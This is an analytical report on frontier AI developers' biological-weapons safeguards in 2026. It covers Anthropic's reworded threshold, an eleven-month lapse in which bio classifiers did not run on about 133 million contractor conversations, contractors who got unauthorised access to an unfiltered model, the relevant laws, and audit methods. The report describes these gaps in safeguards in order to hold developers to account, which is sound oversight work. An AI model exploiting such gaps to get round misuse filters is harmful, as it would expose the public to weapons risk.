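OpenAI's duty to announce a change gives outsiders something to check, but safeguards can weaken while the framework stays the same. GPT-5.5 refused noticeably fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in July 2026 than in May. OpenAI may have deliberately corrected excessive blocking, or the drop may have been a side effect of another update. A commitment about competitors does little to show which explanation is right, because it applies only when the company says it is invoking that commitment.

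### A new definition of the novel weapons threshold

Anthropic has worded its higher biological threshold in three ways since March 2025.

| In force from | Who gets the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift in developing weapons |
| February 2026 | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | The model can "significantly help" |
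| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams without a leading specialist | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |

The May version of the threshold lowers the required potential damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to the scale of COVID-19, but it requires the model to do much more.

Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to track the danger that worried it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' documents, records that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. There is a decent argument for the new wording. A model that saves a virologist a week of reading has arguably "significantly helped", and a threshold that every good model crosses is useless for telling them apart. Whether a model can replace a specialist is a more definite question, though hard to test.

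The trouble is that the change probably altered the answer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on new weapons. The new wording took effect on 26 May. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is very close to the language it had just removed. The August Risk Report likewise accepted that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant uplift, but placed them below the new threshold. A revision that moves a model from one side of a line to the other is more than a clarification. (Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old wording, because of the amount of damage it required.)

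In practice Anthropic strengthened its protections anyway, and biologists who used Fable 5 that summer faced strict restrictions. The new wording matters more for security against theft. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold have security roughly at RAND's SL4, and it has promised that its Risk Reports will discuss any gap between its recommendations and its own measures. The recommendation doesn't yet apply below the threshold. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why a model that could help make new weapons had weaker security than Anthropic recommends.

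Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers it reasonable to take a model filling in for a specialist the team lacks as the main scenario, but worries about a threshold that covers nothing else. Such a threshold would miss a team that already has a specialist but might use a model to work faster or attempt more designs. He says he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act early if a worrying model falls just short. He accepts that rules may need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a decision is pending.

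Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by assessing Mythos 5 under both wordings and publishing both answers.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 disclosed that the company had failed to run the classifiers that block dangerous biology on any conversations between Claude models and contractors hired through outside firms. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed its ASL-3 protections, to April 2026. The contractors rate the models' answers, which helps Anthropic train and test the models.

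The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no logs to review.

Exemptions are sometimes necessary, because some people who test a model's dangerous abilities need access without classifiers. Anthropic said publicly in May 2025 that it manually vetted users with exemptions, and the February Risk Report listed this vetting among its safeguards. But outside firms vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its lower threshold, and that such an attacker could probably have gained access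 before April 2026.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent in those months.

| Stage of the review | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' deliberate safety testing | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read the 62 conversations, along with 30 chosen at random from the safety tests. They found a handful that might be dual use but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

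This result is fairly reassuring about widespread misuse but less so about a single case. If Sonnet 5 recognised half of all dangerous conversations (a made-up figure for illustration), it would miss all of five unrelated ones only about 3% of the time, but it would miss a lone one half the time. The scan also covered only what people asked, not what the models answered, so it could overlook a harmless-looking question with a dangerous answer. If 34 of the 378 safety tests had been disguised misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 34 about one time in twenty.

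Short conversations may also be harmful. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but points out that someone may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single good answer could solve.

Anthropic also disclosed a smaller incident, in which a few contractors gained unauthorised access to models including Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outsider in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or accessed customer data.

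### Why Anthropic corrected its February rating

The February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic wrote it while the contractors still had access, and later said it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the February risk to low, because one of the reasons for its confidence was wrong, though it hadn't found an attack. It also said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry, since the mistake affected so many people for so long before anyone noticed.

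Neither rating has a published number that separates it from the next, so an outsider can't tell how large the correction was. For new weapons, the August report does give figures. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that any one capable group makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is then used or escapes at 5–20% per decade. At the top of each range, that gives

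0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or one in 500 per decade for each group. The report treats one in 50 per decade as a high estimate overall, which is what ten such groups would produce. Mowshowitz finds several of these figures too low, given how many states have pursued such weapons in the past.

A one-in-50 chance per decade is about 0.2% a year. With the hypothetical $10 trillion loss used earlier, the expected cost would be $20 billion a year. Readers who see "low" in a summary probably imagine a smaller figure.

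Whether the lapse broke a commitment depends on how strictly one reads the policy. The standard in force in 2025 required Anthropic to make its models robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" them, though the company said at the time that it couldn't define a precise target for robustness. But a safeguard that doesn't run provides no robustness, so for this traffic Anthropic unknowingly failed to do what it had said it was doing.

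### What other developers have disclosed

The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Every large developer has contractors, internal tools and exemptions, so Anthropic is probably not the only one with gaps. The others probably haven't looked for gaps or haven't disclosed them. Anthropic says it published its failures partly to prompt other developers to check.

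Some developers have disclosed too little for anyone to notice if they broke a commitment. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an early comparison of the reports that followed the first stronger safeguards, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had described a reasonable plan, with decent evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its biological safeguards. xAI said it had installed "filters" against chemical and biological weapons but didn't explain what they were or how well they performed, so almost nothing would count as breaking its promise.

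Developers have also published late. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised a revised version within three months, but published it in August. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. These delays matter in biology because outsiders can't question a release decision until they have seen the tests behind it.

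In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which could have made the models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

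### What the law adds

In the United States, safeguards on the most capable models are still mostly voluntary, as the Belfer Center notes, but several laws now cover part of what developers promise in their safety frameworks.

| Law or proposal | What it adds on biological risk | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers must publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
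| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one that signatories must assess | Published in July 2025 |
| Three proposals in Congress | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | Not law |

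The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details on audits in Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties, or Anthropic's, which is global destabilisation. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

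State law would probably not have changed much in Anthropic's case. California lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway. The duty to report incidents mainly covers actual harm, loss of control over a model and models that deceive their developers, so it doesn't clearly cover a safeguard that fails without any known injury. New York's shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if a company doesn't know that anything is wrong. Anthropic has also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically break the law.

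Illinois's yearly audits come closest to addressing the problem, because an auditor might find a gap that the company has missed. But an eleven-month lapse could begin and end between two audits, and an auditor who examined only the products the developer listed would have missed the contractors.

Under the European code, independent evaluators should generally test models that pose serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Joining the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

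The three proposals in Congress would go furthest. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could judge for themselves whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, instead of relying on the developer's summary.

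Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The catastrophic risks it lists include biological weapons. The proposal partly answers GovAI's complaint that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. But the financial test could exempt a smaller company that releases a very capable open-weight model, whatever the model's biological abilities.

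### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

Biology may have been one reason for the release pause. Anthropic's filters cover biology, and they had been faulty all year, both blocking ordinary science and not running where they should have. But the filters also cover cybersecurity, where developers had seen more alarming behaviour in 2026, so the pause alone is poor evidence that Anthropic had become more worried about biological weapons.

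The pause counts against the harshest reading of the February rewrite. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but nine months later it paused anyway. In April it had added a line to the policy confirming that it remained free to do so. However, because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also end it when it chooses. "Improve" could mean that the filters miss fewer dangerous requests, block fewer harmless ones or withstand longer attacks. Without a published target, nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the company has waited long enough.

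### What an outside auditor would need to see

Outsiders have examined other parts of Anthropic's reports closely. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, with access to unpublished evidence from Anthropic, and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published both this review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned revisions, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

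Biological risks have had less outside review. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model was probably below the novel weapons threshold, but calls it "highly concerning" that Anthropic didn't ask a third party to check. It notes that outside organisations did get early access to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. It says an assessor should at least have all the unpublished data behind the decision and be able to ask follow-up questions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so as of August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

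Anthropic arranged one unusual check on the August report. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic called the resulting criticisms fair and published them, including one that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Mythos 5 is a Claude model, so it can hardly count as an independent judge of Anthropic. But since the company was able to give a model access to those records, it could also show them to a biosecurity expert under a confidentiality agreement.

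An auditor should check different things for different promises. To check that the classifiers are running, the auditor should start with a list of every route to a model, taken from the company's computing records rather than from its safety team. The February report was wrong because its writers hadn't thought of the contractors, and an auditor who relied on the same list would have made the same mistake. The auditor could then send harmless test messages that the classifiers are set to block through each route, at unannounced times, and check that the system stops and records them. One such test on the contractors' platform in June 2025 would have shortened the lapse by ten months.

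The auditor should check exemptions in a similar way, by seeing how many people have them, who vetted each person and when each exemption expires, and then investigating a random sample. A sample of 50 would very probably have shown that Anthropic hadn't vetted most of the people using its models without classifiers.

To judge the change to the novel weapons threshold, the auditor would mostly need dates. If Anthropic's staff drafted the new wording before they saw strong biology results from Mythos 5, the company's claim that the change was a clarification is much more believable. If they began drafting after an early version had done well, the critics are probably right. The auditor could settle this with drafts, test logs and messages between the people involved, but not with published reports.

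An auditor's independence also depends on the terms of its work. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, has published its terms. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, accepts no payment that depends on the results, and writes its own conclusions. Developers can remove confidential business information from its reports but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio says whether a removal affects the conclusion. These terms were written for testing models, but they would also suit an audit of commitments. The auditor should also keep the right to return without notice, since a safeguard that works during an inspection may not be working a month later.

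The auditor could then publish one of three findings for each promise: the company kept it, the company broke it, or the wording is too vague to tell. Promises that rely on "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimize" would probably get the third finding, and the developer would have to write a clearer promise or explain why it preferred the vague one.
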